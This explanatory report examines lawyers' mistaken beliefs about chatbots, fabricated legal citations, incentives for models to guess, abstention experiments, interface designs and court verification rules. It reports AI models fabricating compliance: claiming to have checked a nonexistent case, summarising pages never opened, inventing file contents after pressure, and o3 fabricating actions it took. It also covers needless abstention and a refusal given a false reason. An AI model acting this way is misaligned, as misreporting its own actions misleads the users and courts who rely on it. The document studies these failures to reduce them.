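*User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025) studied real conversations in which people seemed to expect something a chatbot could not do. The conversations come from WildChat, a public collection of over a million chats between users and a free chatbot from April 2023 to May 2024. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models and could only read and write text. It could not search the web, run programs, receive files or remember earlier sessions, so it could not read a web page when a user asked it to.

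The researchers started with 11,429 English conversations that contained Python code. Language models flagged those that might show one of eight mistaken expectations, and at least one researcher read each flagged conversation. After removing duplicates and conversations partly in other languages, the researchers had 754, of which 450 showed at least one of the expectations. The most common, in 221 conversations, was that the chatbot could open a link or otherwise read the web. Some users may only have been testing the chatbot, so asking it to do something doesn't prove they believed it could.

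O'Brien and colleagues sorted the chatbot's replies into five kinds, which could occur together in one conversation.

| Kind of reply | Example | What it reveals about the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing | Replied that it could not browse the internet | States the limit |
| Answering with a qualification | Wrote a program to collect data from a web page it had not seen, and noted that the page's structure might differ | Hints at the limit, but reads like a routine disclaimer |
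| Switching to another task | Supplied a program that would do a calculation, instead of the result | Leaves the user to guess why |
| Fabricating compliance | Listed "key points" from a linked page that in fact described a different method | Suggests that the missing ability exists |
| Attempting the task without mentioning a limit | Worked out a sum as text, as if it were a calculator | Nothing, and a correct answer can strengthen the belief |

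Users see the limit stated outright only when the chatbot refuses a request, and even then the reason given can be wrong. In one conversation the chatbot declined to collect data from a website on the grounds that doing so was "unethical", when in fact it had no internet access.

The researchers counted only the refusals, by searching for phrases such as "I cannot". Of the 450 conversations, 138 (30.7%) contained at least one. The rate was 62.9% when users wanted a picture or other non-text output, but 25.3% when they wanted the chatbot to use the web. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because a text-only chatbot can't easily fake a picture but can easily write a summary of a page it never opened. An invented case is also easy to write, so Schwartz's requests belong with those that chatbots refused less often. ChatGPT's statement that it had confirmed *Varghese* "upon double-checking"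 is a clear example of fabricated compliance.

Users also seemed to learn more from failures they could see. Of the 144 internet addresses from which someone had expected web access, 26 (18%) had another such request in a later conversation. None of the 62 addresses with requests for pictures or other non-text output had a second one. The people who made those requests may have learned from the refusals, or they may have stopped using the chatbot, and the logs don't show which.

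### Three replies to "Is Varghese a real case?"

What a chatbot should have answered depends on whether it could search. With access to a case database, it could have run a search and reported that it had found no supporting case. An illustrative reply might read:

> I searched CourtListener for the case name and for 925 F.3d 1339. I found no decision called *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. The citation leads to a page of *J.D. v. Azar*, a decision by a different court. I have not found a case that supports your argument.

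This reply reports a search that found nothing. The lawyer believed ChatGPT was a search engine and so expected it to be able to do this, but it could not. The reply also names the database, so he can judge how much the empty result matters. If the model had not run a search, however, "I have not found a case" would be another fabrication and would strengthen the belief that the chatbot searches.

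A chatbot that cannot search should decline to vouch for the citation:

> I can't confirm that. I have no way to look up cases in this conversation, and I wrote that citation without a source, so the case may not exist. I suggest looking up 925 F.3d 1339 in a case database before you rely on it.

The reason the model gives for refusing matters as much as the refusal. "I'm not sure" would not correct the belief that the model works like a search engine, because a search engine can also return uncertain results. This behaviour also requires little judgment from the model, because it depends on whether a search has taken place, not on whether *Varghese* is real. A developer can test it by comparing the reply with the software's record of searches.

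The third behaviour is to state which parts of an answer come from a fetched source:

> I opened the Eleventh Circuit's website, which lists two of the three judges I named. I have no source for the rest. I wrote the case name, the citation and the quotations without opening any document.

This reply shows that the existence of a judge, like the one Schwartz looked up, is not evidence that the case exists. The same behaviour would help with edits and summaries. ChatGPT could have ended Gottlieb's shortened brief with a list of the citations it had added or altered. For Aarons, it could have cited the transcript page for each piece of testimony and marked the statements it had no page for. In *Farris*, the AI tool could have marked the three quotations as its own wording.

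A model's statement about its sources is also generated text, so a model can write that it opened a page it never opened. O'Brien and colleagues quote a technical report which found that o3, an OpenAI model, "frequently fabricates actions it took to fulfill user requests". A record kept by the surrounding software is better evidence of what the model fetched than the model's own statement.

None of these replies would have helped Cranford in *Johnson*, who saw only the text that Reeves had pasted into the motion.

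### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a two-part explanation of why models so seldom answer in these ways. The first part is about pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. The paper proves that pretraining produces errors even if every statement in the text is true.

The proof shows that writing only valid statements is at least as hard as judging whether statements are valid, because a model that can do the first could also do the second. Roughly, a model's error rate when writing is at least twice its error rate when judging an even mixture of valid and invalid statements. Judging is hard when the facts follow no pattern. For example, a model that has not learned a person's birthday cannot work it out from other facts about them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once,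 a model that has had only pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

Case citations are arbitrary, like birthdays. Nothing about a dispute over a delayed flight determines the volume and page where the court's decision appears. The citation of an obscure case may also appear only once in the training text.

The second part concerns the later training that turns the model into a useful assistant. Developers judge their models by standard tests, most of which give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 50% chance of being right, guessing scores 0.5 points on average and abstaining scores 0. Even a 1% chance makes guessing the better choice. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

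The result changes if wrong answers lose points. With a 3-point penalty, the same guess scores 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1 on average, so a model does better to abstain.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score of a guess with a 50% chance | Score for abstaining | A guess pays if its chance of being right is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | −1 | 0 | 75% |
| 9 | −4 | 0 | 90% |

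The penalty for a wrong answer has to be *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) to make guessing worthwhile only above a confidence level *t*. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for the 75% level, but their formula gives 3.) They propose that the standard tests adopt such penalties and state the confidence level in each question's instructions. They argue that a separate test for hallucination would not be enough, because a model that abstains would still score lower than one that guesses on all the others.

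Human ratings may also lead models to give confident answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes how developers train models on people's preferences between answers, and people often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one.

Search reduces these errors but doesn't remove the incentive to guess. As Kalai and colleagues point out, ordinary scoring still rewards a guess when the search doesn't produce a confident answer. A search will not produce one when a lawyer asks for support on a point that no court has decided.

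Telling a model not to guess may not help much either. When Kalai and colleagues asked a leading open model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Demir cites a legal study in which researchers told models to stop if an argument had no factual basis, but most of them produced arguments anyway. A lawyer who adds "only cite real cases" to a prompt should therefore not expect that to replace checking the citations.

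### A legal test with the right answer removed

Demir's experiment with missing holdings measures how often models guess about legal authority. Its items come from CaseHOLD, a test built from US court opinions. When judges cite a case, they often summarise its holding in brackets, and CaseHOLD hides that summary for the model to identify. Demir replaced the right holding in a random 31% of the 5,314 items, so the correct answer for those items was "none of these".

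In one such item, a court cites *In re Bernal* when explaining that it will not introduce a remedy that looks better in hindsight. The replacement holding, which is about claims and remedies sought too late, sounds as if it could belong there, and all six language models chose it.

Demir also tested four decision models, a type of product that first appeared in September 2026. These models are built on language models but return a probability for each option instead of writing text. Three of the four correctly chose "none" for the *Bernal* item.

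| Model | Type | Picked a holding when none was right | Abstained when the right holding was there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | Decision model | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| d1-ultra | Decision model | 41.0% | 9.5% |
| pplx-decider v1.2 | Decision model | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | Decision model | 60.8% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Language model | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Language model | 61.6% | 7.0% |
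| Mistral Small 2603 | Language model | 65.1% | 7.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Language model | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Language model | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Language model | 85.6% | 2.1% |

Jev guessed least often when no holding was right, but it also abstained needlessly on about a quarter of the items that did have a right answer (about 955 times, compared with about 153 for Gemini). Its caution helped less than the table suggests, because a model can also pick a wrong holding when the right one is there. If those errors count too, Demir's figures imply that Jev gave a wrong holding in about 18% of all items, Gemini in about 19%, and GLM 5.3 Flash, the language model closest to Jev in price, in about 34%.

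Demir then had the software accept Gemini's answer only when pplx-decider chose the same option, and send the remaining items to a person. On the 3,720 items used for this comparison, wrong holdings fell from 18.4% to 9.4% of all items, while correct answers barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.0%. The reviewer had more work, because the share of items sent for review even though the right holding was among the options rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

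This does not necessarily support Rajan's use of one chatbot to write his brief and another to verify it. Demir's two models each read the court's passage and chose from the same fixed list, and a person reviewed any item on which they disagreed. A chatbot that checks another's finished brief may not have the court's text to compare it with, and no person checked Rajan's brief after the second chatbot did.

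These language models were mostly small and ran at low reasoning settings, so larger models that reason for longer might guess less. But more reasoning does not reliably help. Demir cites AbstentionBench, a 2025 study by Kirichenko and colleagues, which found across twenty datasets that training a model to reason can make it worse at abstaining. The test of these models also covers only one kind of missing authority. A model might do better or worse with a case that does not exist or that a later court has overruled.

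Demir also trained Qwen3-8B, a small model that a law firm could run on its own computer. Before training, it picked a wrong holding in 21.8% of the items that had no right one, and abstained needlessly in 58.1% of the items that did. After Demir trained it on 10,000 items with the correct answers, needless abstentions fell to 7.2% and wrong picks rose to 38.1%. When Demir instead trained it to copy Jev's probabilities, it abstained needlessly in 24.6% and picked a wrong holding in 31.2%. How often a model abstains therefore depends heavily on how its developer trains it, as Kalai and colleagues' account would predict.

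### How often current models guess

Larger models also differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, includes questions about law in its test of factual recall, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The company reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct (wrong answers, partial answers and questions the model did not attempt).

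The lowest rate on the test was 4%, shared by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort.

A rate of 59% means that a model gave wrong answers to 59% of the questions it didn't answer correctly, not that 59% of all its answers were wrong. Suppose two models each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. A model with a rate of 4% gives wrong answers to 16 of the other 400, and one with a rate of 59% gives wrong answers to 236. Real models also differ in how much they know. GPT-6.2 Astra was second only to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy, so it had fewer questions left to guess at than most models. A model that knows little can also have a low rate because it seldom tries to answer. LFM3-1.7B,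 a very small model, had the third-lowest rate, 8%.

The company also calculates a net score that subtracts a point for each wrong answer, as in the second row of the penalty table above. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest net score, 67, and answered 79% of the questions correctly, so it answered about 12% wrong, which is more than half of those it did not get right. A one-point penalty evidently still allows a lot of guessing. Lawyers would probably want a higher penalty, because a single invented case can lead to a fine.

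These rates come from general questions that models answer from memory, so a product that searches case law could behave differently. They show that developers can already build capable models that rarely guess, but not that newer models always guess less. Liu and colleagues found no steady decline in invented citations from one ChatGPT model to the next.

### The cost of abstaining too often

A tool that keeps returning "I found nothing" may be safe but of little use. Lawyers might also learn to ignore the message, even when it is correct.

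Demir's figures show how this could happen. About 55% of Jev's abstentions were correct, compared with 87% of Gemini's. But the right holding was missing from 31% of the test items, and it may be missing less often in ordinary legal research. If it were missing from only 5% of requests and the error rates stayed the same, about 12% of Jev's abstentions and 44% of Gemini's would be correct. A lawyer who kept finding the authority after the tool had reported none would have good reason to stop believing the tool.

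The chat logs contain some direct evidence that people press on after a refusal. One user insisted after a refusal, "You are able to give the output just give it". Another kept asking for the contents of a file on a computer that the chatbot could not reach. The chatbot first said it had no access to the file, but eventually made up the contents. These exchanges show that when a model gives in after a few requests, its users learn that asking again works. The refusals were correct, so they do not test whether needless ones teach people to ignore a tool. O'Brien and colleagues add that pressing on may be rational, because users know that a chatbot can be wrong about its own abilities.

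A model can still give much of the useful information in an answer if it abstains only on the part it can't support. For each of six legal questions, Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote three answers, one of them a broad refusal. The refusals avoided unsupported claims but also withheld information that the law did support. They recommend that a system narrow its answer, ask for a missing fact, warn the user or correct a false premise where that is enough. Because they wrote the answers themselves, the exercise illustrates these options but doesn't measure how models behave.

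ChatGPT could have given Schwartz a narrower answer, explaining that the Montreal Convention sets a two-year limit but that it could not cite a decision pausing the limit for an airline's bankruptcy, or search for one. He would have kept the useful background and known what he still had to find.

The objection is weakest when the chatbot declines to vouch for a citation. If it can search, it can look up the citation and report what it finds. If it can't, the lawyer spends about a minute looking up the case. Checking whether a real case supports a point takes longer, so the chatbot wastes more of the lawyer's time if it needlessly declines to answer that question.

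The right amount of caution depends on how much worse a wrong citation is than an unnecessary review. Demir knows of no measured figure for this ratio and tried several. When a wrong citation was counted as ten times worse, the best arrangement for most pairs of models sent more than half of the items to a person and cut wrong citations to about 2% or less. That much review would disappoint a lawyer who bought the tool to avoid reading cases, but it would be much less of a burden to one who already reads every opinion before citing it, as courts require.

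## Interface designs that would correct the beliefs

The software around a model can display information that the model did not write. It records whether a search ran, and it can look up a citation in a database even if the model has already written that the case is real. A developer could use these features to correct a mistaken belief without waiting for a model that describes its limits accurately.

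A design is useful if it makes people check a tool's answers more, especially the wrong ones. The experiments below mostly measured overreliance, which means accepting a tool's output when it is wrong. Their participants were students or members of the public, so applying the results to lawyers takes some guesswork.

### Standing notices

In early 2023, ChatGPT's notice said that the chatbot "may occasionally generate incorrect information". By 2025, the notice no longer included the word "occasionally" and advised users to check important information. Claude's notice was similar.

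A standing notice appears with every answer, so it can't help a user tell a real case from an invented one. The notice accompanies 100% of both real and invented cases, so the ratio in the odds formula used earlier for a chatbot's "yes" is 1, and the odds that a particular case is real don't change. At most, the notice can make a user more suspicious of every answer.

Users can also accept a general notice about "mistakes" and still hold any of the mistaken beliefs. For example, someone who asked for an edit can take the word to mean clumsy sentences.

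Seymour and colleagues cite research in which search engines' limited explanations did not seem to change how users thought the engines worked. They also cite a comparison of two kinds of explanation for a system that takes requests in ordinary language. One described how the system handled a request, and the other described how other people had worded theirs. Neither greatly improved users' understanding, but people who were told how others had worded their requests revised their own more and completed their tasks more successfully. A legal product might therefore do better to show how a careful lawyer checked a similar answer than to explain language models.

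A warning about a particular task sometimes works, as the warning about summaries did in the Boston University experiment. A chatbot could display "No case database searched" only when an answer cites cases and no search has run. Because the notice wouldn't appear with every answer, users would learn something from it about the one they were reading. It would also directly contradict the belief that a chatbot is a search engine, which the general warning that it "can make mistakes" does not.

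### Doubt in the answer

A model can also express doubt about some answers and not others. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, asked 404 people medical questions. Some saw answers from a fictional search engine built on a language model. When these answers included first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but", participants were less confident in the system, agreed with it less often and got more questions right. They seem to have improved because they accepted fewer wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

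A lawyer may read a model's "It's not clear" as a comment on unsettled law and ask for more cases, whereas "I'm not sure this case exists" is much harder to misread.

This design works only if the model reports low confidence when its answers are likely to be wrong. In a pilot for the experiment on missing holdings, Demir asked GPT-6 Luna to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 on 1,000 items. When none of the holdings was right, it still picked one 60% of the time, and its average confidence in those wrong picks was 91. A lawyer who saw that rating would probably have trusted the answer more. The ratings were somewhat informative, since rejecting every answer rated below 90 reduced the wrong picks. But a developer can find a useful cut-off only by testing the model on questions with known answers. A label based on such a test would be safer than the model's own rating.

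A model's warnings about uncertain citations can also get lost before a brief reaches the court. A model asked to write a brief can't put "I'm not sure" in the brief itself, and a lawyer who copies only the argument leaves out any warnings around it. A product could highlight every unchecked citation in the exported document until someone checks it. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, the highlighting might have reached Cranford, unless Reeves had removed it or pasted the text without formatting.

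### Links to sources

Links let users check an answer, but the evidence on whether people use them is mixed. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran a think-aloud study with 16 people, then an experiment with 308 (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 2025). Explanations made participants rely more on the model's answers, whether right or wrong. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the model provided sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

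The students in Seymour and colleagues' study mostly left Copilot's links unopened. The presence of links eased their worries about hallucinations, and some preferred Copilot to chatbots that had given them no links. One student said, "I don't want to spend more time on it". The researchers also found that a wrong source could look just as plausible as a wrong sentence in the answer. They concluded that people can treat links as a quick sign that an answer is true instead of as a reason to check it.

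These findings don't necessarily conflict. A source can help people notice a wrong answer if they read it, but it can make them trust that answer more if they don't. Whether they read it probably depends on how much time they have and what they think is at stake. A lawyer has more at stake than a student planning a day out, but often has less time.

The result about contradictions may not apply to lawyers who already have an explanation for them, as Schwartz did for the oddities in *Varghese*.

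When the students did want to check an answer, they usually went to Google, although many thought Copilot was summarising a web search. Seymour and colleagues suggest a button that opens the user's question in a search engine, or a display of search results beside the answer. For a lawyer, the button should open the citation in a case database instead. A legal product could also print the court's own words next to each claim, so the lawyer can compare the two without leaving the page. The experiments described here provide no evidence for either legal version, but both would take less effort than opening a link and finding the right paragraph.

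### Steps that users must complete

A stronger design makes the user do something before the tool will continue. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos gave 199 people a simulated AI's advice on swapping ingredients to cut the carbohydrates in a meal. They tried three ways of slowing people down:

- showing the advice only when the participant asked for it
- asking for the participant's own decision before showing the advice
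- making the participant wait before the advice appeared

These designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation straight away, but did not eliminate it. They helped people who enjoy effortful thinking the most. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, so a company that competes on customer satisfaction has a reason not to use them.

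Forcing people to think may also correct the belief itself. Seymour and colleagues cite a study by Do and colleagues in which making people think more slowly about an AI system helped them understand what knowledge it used and how.

None of these steps came at the point where a lawyer copies text into a brief. To be effective, a step at that point would have to require something a careless user can't supply. The box that Morgan & Morgan added to its platform after *Wadsworth* doesn't do this, because a user can click it without reading anything.

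A stricter version could block the export of a citation until the lawyer pastes in the sentence of the opinion that supports the point. Ordinary software could then confirm that the opinion contains that sentence. A lawyer with an invented case would have no opinion to copy from. In *Farris*, Howe would have had to search *Washington* for a passage reversing the sentence increase, and would probably have noticed that the court had upheld it.

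A determined user could get round this by retyping the text, switching to another tool or asking a chatbot to pick a sentence. The software would reject a sentence that the chatbot had made up, but not a real sentence that has nothing to do with the point. The step would also take several minutes for each case, and the lawyers who most need it may be in the greatest hurry. Renfer, who "panicked" three days before Christmas, might have used a tool without this step.

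### Automatic lookup of every citation

Citation lookup requires less effort from the user. The software finds each citation in a draft, sends the volume, reporter and page to a case database, and compares the case name there with the one in the draft. It then marks the citation as found, not found or mismatched. A program can do this without a language model, so the result does not depend on a model's information about the case.

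Suppose a brief has 20 citations. Two are to invented cases, and one is to a real case that the brief misdescribes. The other 17 are sound, but the database lacks two of them, which is close to the share that CourtListener lacked in Liu and colleagues' test.

| Citation | Number | Result | What the lawyer still has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, leads nowhere | 1 | Not found | Search elsewhere, then delete it |
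| Invented, leads to another case | 1 | Name does not match | Open the page, then delete it |
| Real, but missing from the database | 2 | Not found | Find it in another database |
| Real, but misdescribed | 1 | Found | Read the opinion |
| Real and sound | 15 | Found | Read the opinion |

The lookup flags four citations, including both invented cases. The other two are real cases, and checking them is a little extra work for the lawyer. The lookup misses the misdescribed case because that case exists.

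In this example, 3 of the 20 citations were bad before the lookup, or 15%. Among the 16 marked "found", 1 is bad, or about 6%. So the mark makes a citation more trustworthy, but it is no evidence about the error that remains. If the mark is a green tick, a lawyer may think it means the case supports the point. The label "Case exists, holding not checked" would be more accurate.

A "not found" result also needs an explanation, because a lawyer may otherwise explain it away, as Schwartz did when his own search for *Varghese* failed. The students in the Copilot study often blamed their own prompts when Copilot didn't give them what they wanted, and a lawyer could similarly blame a typing error. The software should show whether the database doesn't cover the opinion or the citation is wrong. For *Varghese*, it could report that the database has volume 925 of F.3d and that no case of that name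 begins on page 1339.

This makes it much less plausible that the case exists but is hard to find. If a free database doesn't hold a Westlaw number, the message should only tell the lawyer to look elsewhere.

Like a manual check, the lookup has to cover the final draft. A lookup built into a chatbot misses citations that come from another tool or a colleague, so it is better to run the lookup in the word processor just before filing.

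The evidence for lookup is about how many errors software can find, and Liu and colleagues did not test how lawyers respond to flags. A lawyer who sees two real cases flagged by mistake might dismiss the next two flags, although each false alarm takes only a minute or so to resolve.

### Checking whether a case supports the point

Misdescribed cases are common enough to need a separate check of whether the cited opinion supports the brief's claim. The software has to start with the full text of the opinion, not just a retrieved passage. It then has to separate the claim from the rest of the brief's sentence, find the part of the opinion that bears on it, and work out whether that part gives the court's own view. It also has to check which court decided the case, when, and whether a later decision overruled it.

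A support checker must also be able to answer that nothing in the opinion supports the claim. Most of the models in Demir's experiment struggled with this answer. The experiment also differed from checking a brief, because the models saw a passage in which a later court cited the case, not the cited opinion itself. A developer would need to test the checker on briefs and full opinions.

Cost should not be the main obstacle. One of Demir's decision models, pplx-decider, cost about 1.2 cents per 1,000 questions. Full opinions are far longer than the passages in the test, but checking 20 citations should still cost little compared with a lawyer's time. A firm could also use the decision models' probabilities to set how cautious the check is. When Demir set pplx-decider to reject only 4.2% of the items that had a right holding, it rejected 57.7% of the items that had none. If those rates applied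 to briefs, a lawyer would see few false alarms but would miss about two in five misdescribed cases.

Quotations are easier to check because ordinary software can search an opinion for the quoted words and show the nearest match if they don't appear. Such a search would have exposed most or all of the false quotations in *Noland*. The software would have to allow for legitimate edits, such as omissions and altered words in square brackets, and for misread letters in scanned opinions. It would still flag a false quotation that resembles no sentence in the opinion.

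For claims about a case's holding, the safest display would put the brief's sentence beside the passage the software found and let the lawyer decide whether the passage supports it. If the software gave only a verdict, such as "supported", the lawyer would again be asking an AI tool whether the citation was good.

### Which design fits which belief

The table matches each belief to the design that seems most likely to correct it. "Tested" means an experiment on a different task found that a similar design reduced overreliance. "Inference" means the match is based only on how the mistakes happened.

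| Belief | Design | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot is a search engine | "No case database searched" next to the citations | Inference |
| | First-person doubt about cases the model has not looked up | Tested on medical questions |
| A chatbot can confirm its own cases | A database lookup whenever the user asks if a case is real | Inference |
| An edit leaves citations alone | Changes marked by ordinary software, then a lookup on the final draft | Inference |
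| A legal product is safe | Sources with each answer | Tested in an experiment with 308 people; students in a separate study often left links unopened |
| | The court's words next to each claim, with a search for every quotation | Inference |
| The text needs checking, but someone else will do it or there will be time later | A forced pause or a decision before seeing the advice | Tested on meal choices |
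| | No export until the lawyer supplies a supporting sentence | Inference |

The tested designs reduced overreliance, which is different from correcting a belief. With a lookup, a lawyer could accept fewer invented cases and still think that the chatbot searches for real cases. That would be enough to protect the court. But the same lawyer could repeat the mistake with a tool that has no lookup, much as Cohen did not connect Bard with what newspapers had written about ChatGPT.

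The changes to editing tools are probably the easiest to justify, because a lawyer who asks for shorter sentences loses nothing when the software marks every citation that changed. For a summary like Aarons's, the product could flag any witness whose name is not in the record.

### Rules that put the check on the signer

Courts and legislatures can't easily redesign chatbots, but they can decide what a lawyer promises by signing a filing. An early proposal from the Fifth Circuit would have required lawyers to certify that they had drafted a document without generative AI or that a human had checked all the generated text for accuracy. An article in Texas Lawbook criticized the proposal as largely redundant and likely to cause side disputes, and the court did not adopt it. The proposal would also have missed some of the mistakes that came up in the hearings, since Cranford could honestly have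 certified that he knew of no AI in the *Johnson* motions.

Newer rules cover every citation, whatever its source. Under the Supreme Court of Texas' *Preliminary Approval of Amendments to Texas Rule of Civil Procedure 13* (2026), dated 26 June, anyone who signs a filing, even a person without a lawyer, would represent that they had verified its accuracy, including that "the legal citations, quotations, and holdings are not fabricated". A matching rule for appeals also covers citations to the trial record, so it would apply to invented testimony like that in Aarons's brief.

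The Texas proposal's wording would make a lawyer's beliefs matter less. Under federal Rule 11, lawyers certify what they believe after a reasonable inquiry. The proposal keeps similar language for its ban on groundless filings, but not for the promise to verify. A lawyer who didn't verify because they thought ChatGPT was a search engine would still have broken that promise. The belief could affect the penalty, because judges would have to presume good faith and keep any sanction proportionate.

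The proposal does not cover disputes about how to interpret a real case. That makes sense, since lawyers routinely argue about what cases hold, but it could leave judges to decide when a bad reading becomes a fabricated holding.

The Texas court expected the amendment to take effect on 1 October 2026, after a comment period that ended on 1 September. But the list of orders published by the Supreme Court of Texas (2026) shows no final approval of the amendment up to 6 November, although it does show final approval of other rule changes on 2 October.

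California has gone further and passed a statute, SB 574. The state Assembly approved it 75 to 0 on 31 August (Farella Braun + Martel, *SB 574 Advances*, 2026). The Governor announced on 30 September that lawyers may not fully hand over core legal work to AI (Governor of California, *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Carolino, *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys’ generative AI use*, 2026).

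Under SB 574, a filing may not contain a citation that a responsible attorney has not "personally read and verified". Carolino quotes the law firm Holland & Knight as noting that this covers citations from associates, paralegals, research services and earlier briefs. Lunsford's practice in *Johnson* of relying on whoever added a case to check it would therefore not be enough. Farella Braun + Martel writes in *California's SB 574* that the requirement may be the surest way to keep invented cases out of the record, but that it could significantly affect how firms prepare filings.

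"Personally read" is also more specific than "verify". Rajan argued that a standing order had not clearly required a human to do the checking, and the Louisiana lawyer said she had verified her citations with a Westlaw product. Neither could have met a requirement to personally read the cases by using a second AI tool.

The State Bar of California has separately proposed changing the rules of professional conduct, after a letter from the state's Supreme Court in August 2025 prompted it to do so (State Bar of California, *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence*). The changes would cover competence, communication with clients, confidentiality, honesty towards courts and supervision (California Courts Newsroom, *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output*, 2026). Public comment closed on 6 August 2026, and in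 October Demir listed the proposal as not yet adopted.

Florida's high court adopted a rule of this kind in May 2026. It requires signers to represent that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited", as LawNext's *Florida Supreme Court Tackles AI Hallucinations With New Rule* (2026) reports. It is too early to tell whether such rules reduce false citations.

A signature has the same weakness as Morgan & Morgan's box, because someone can sign without checking, or after checking only an earlier draft. By his own account, Gottlieb could have signed any of these promises sincerely. A court's electronic filing system could instead look up every citation and show the results before the lawyer signs. The misdescribed case in the 20-citation brief would still pass, so the screen would have to make clear that the system had checked only whether the cases exist.
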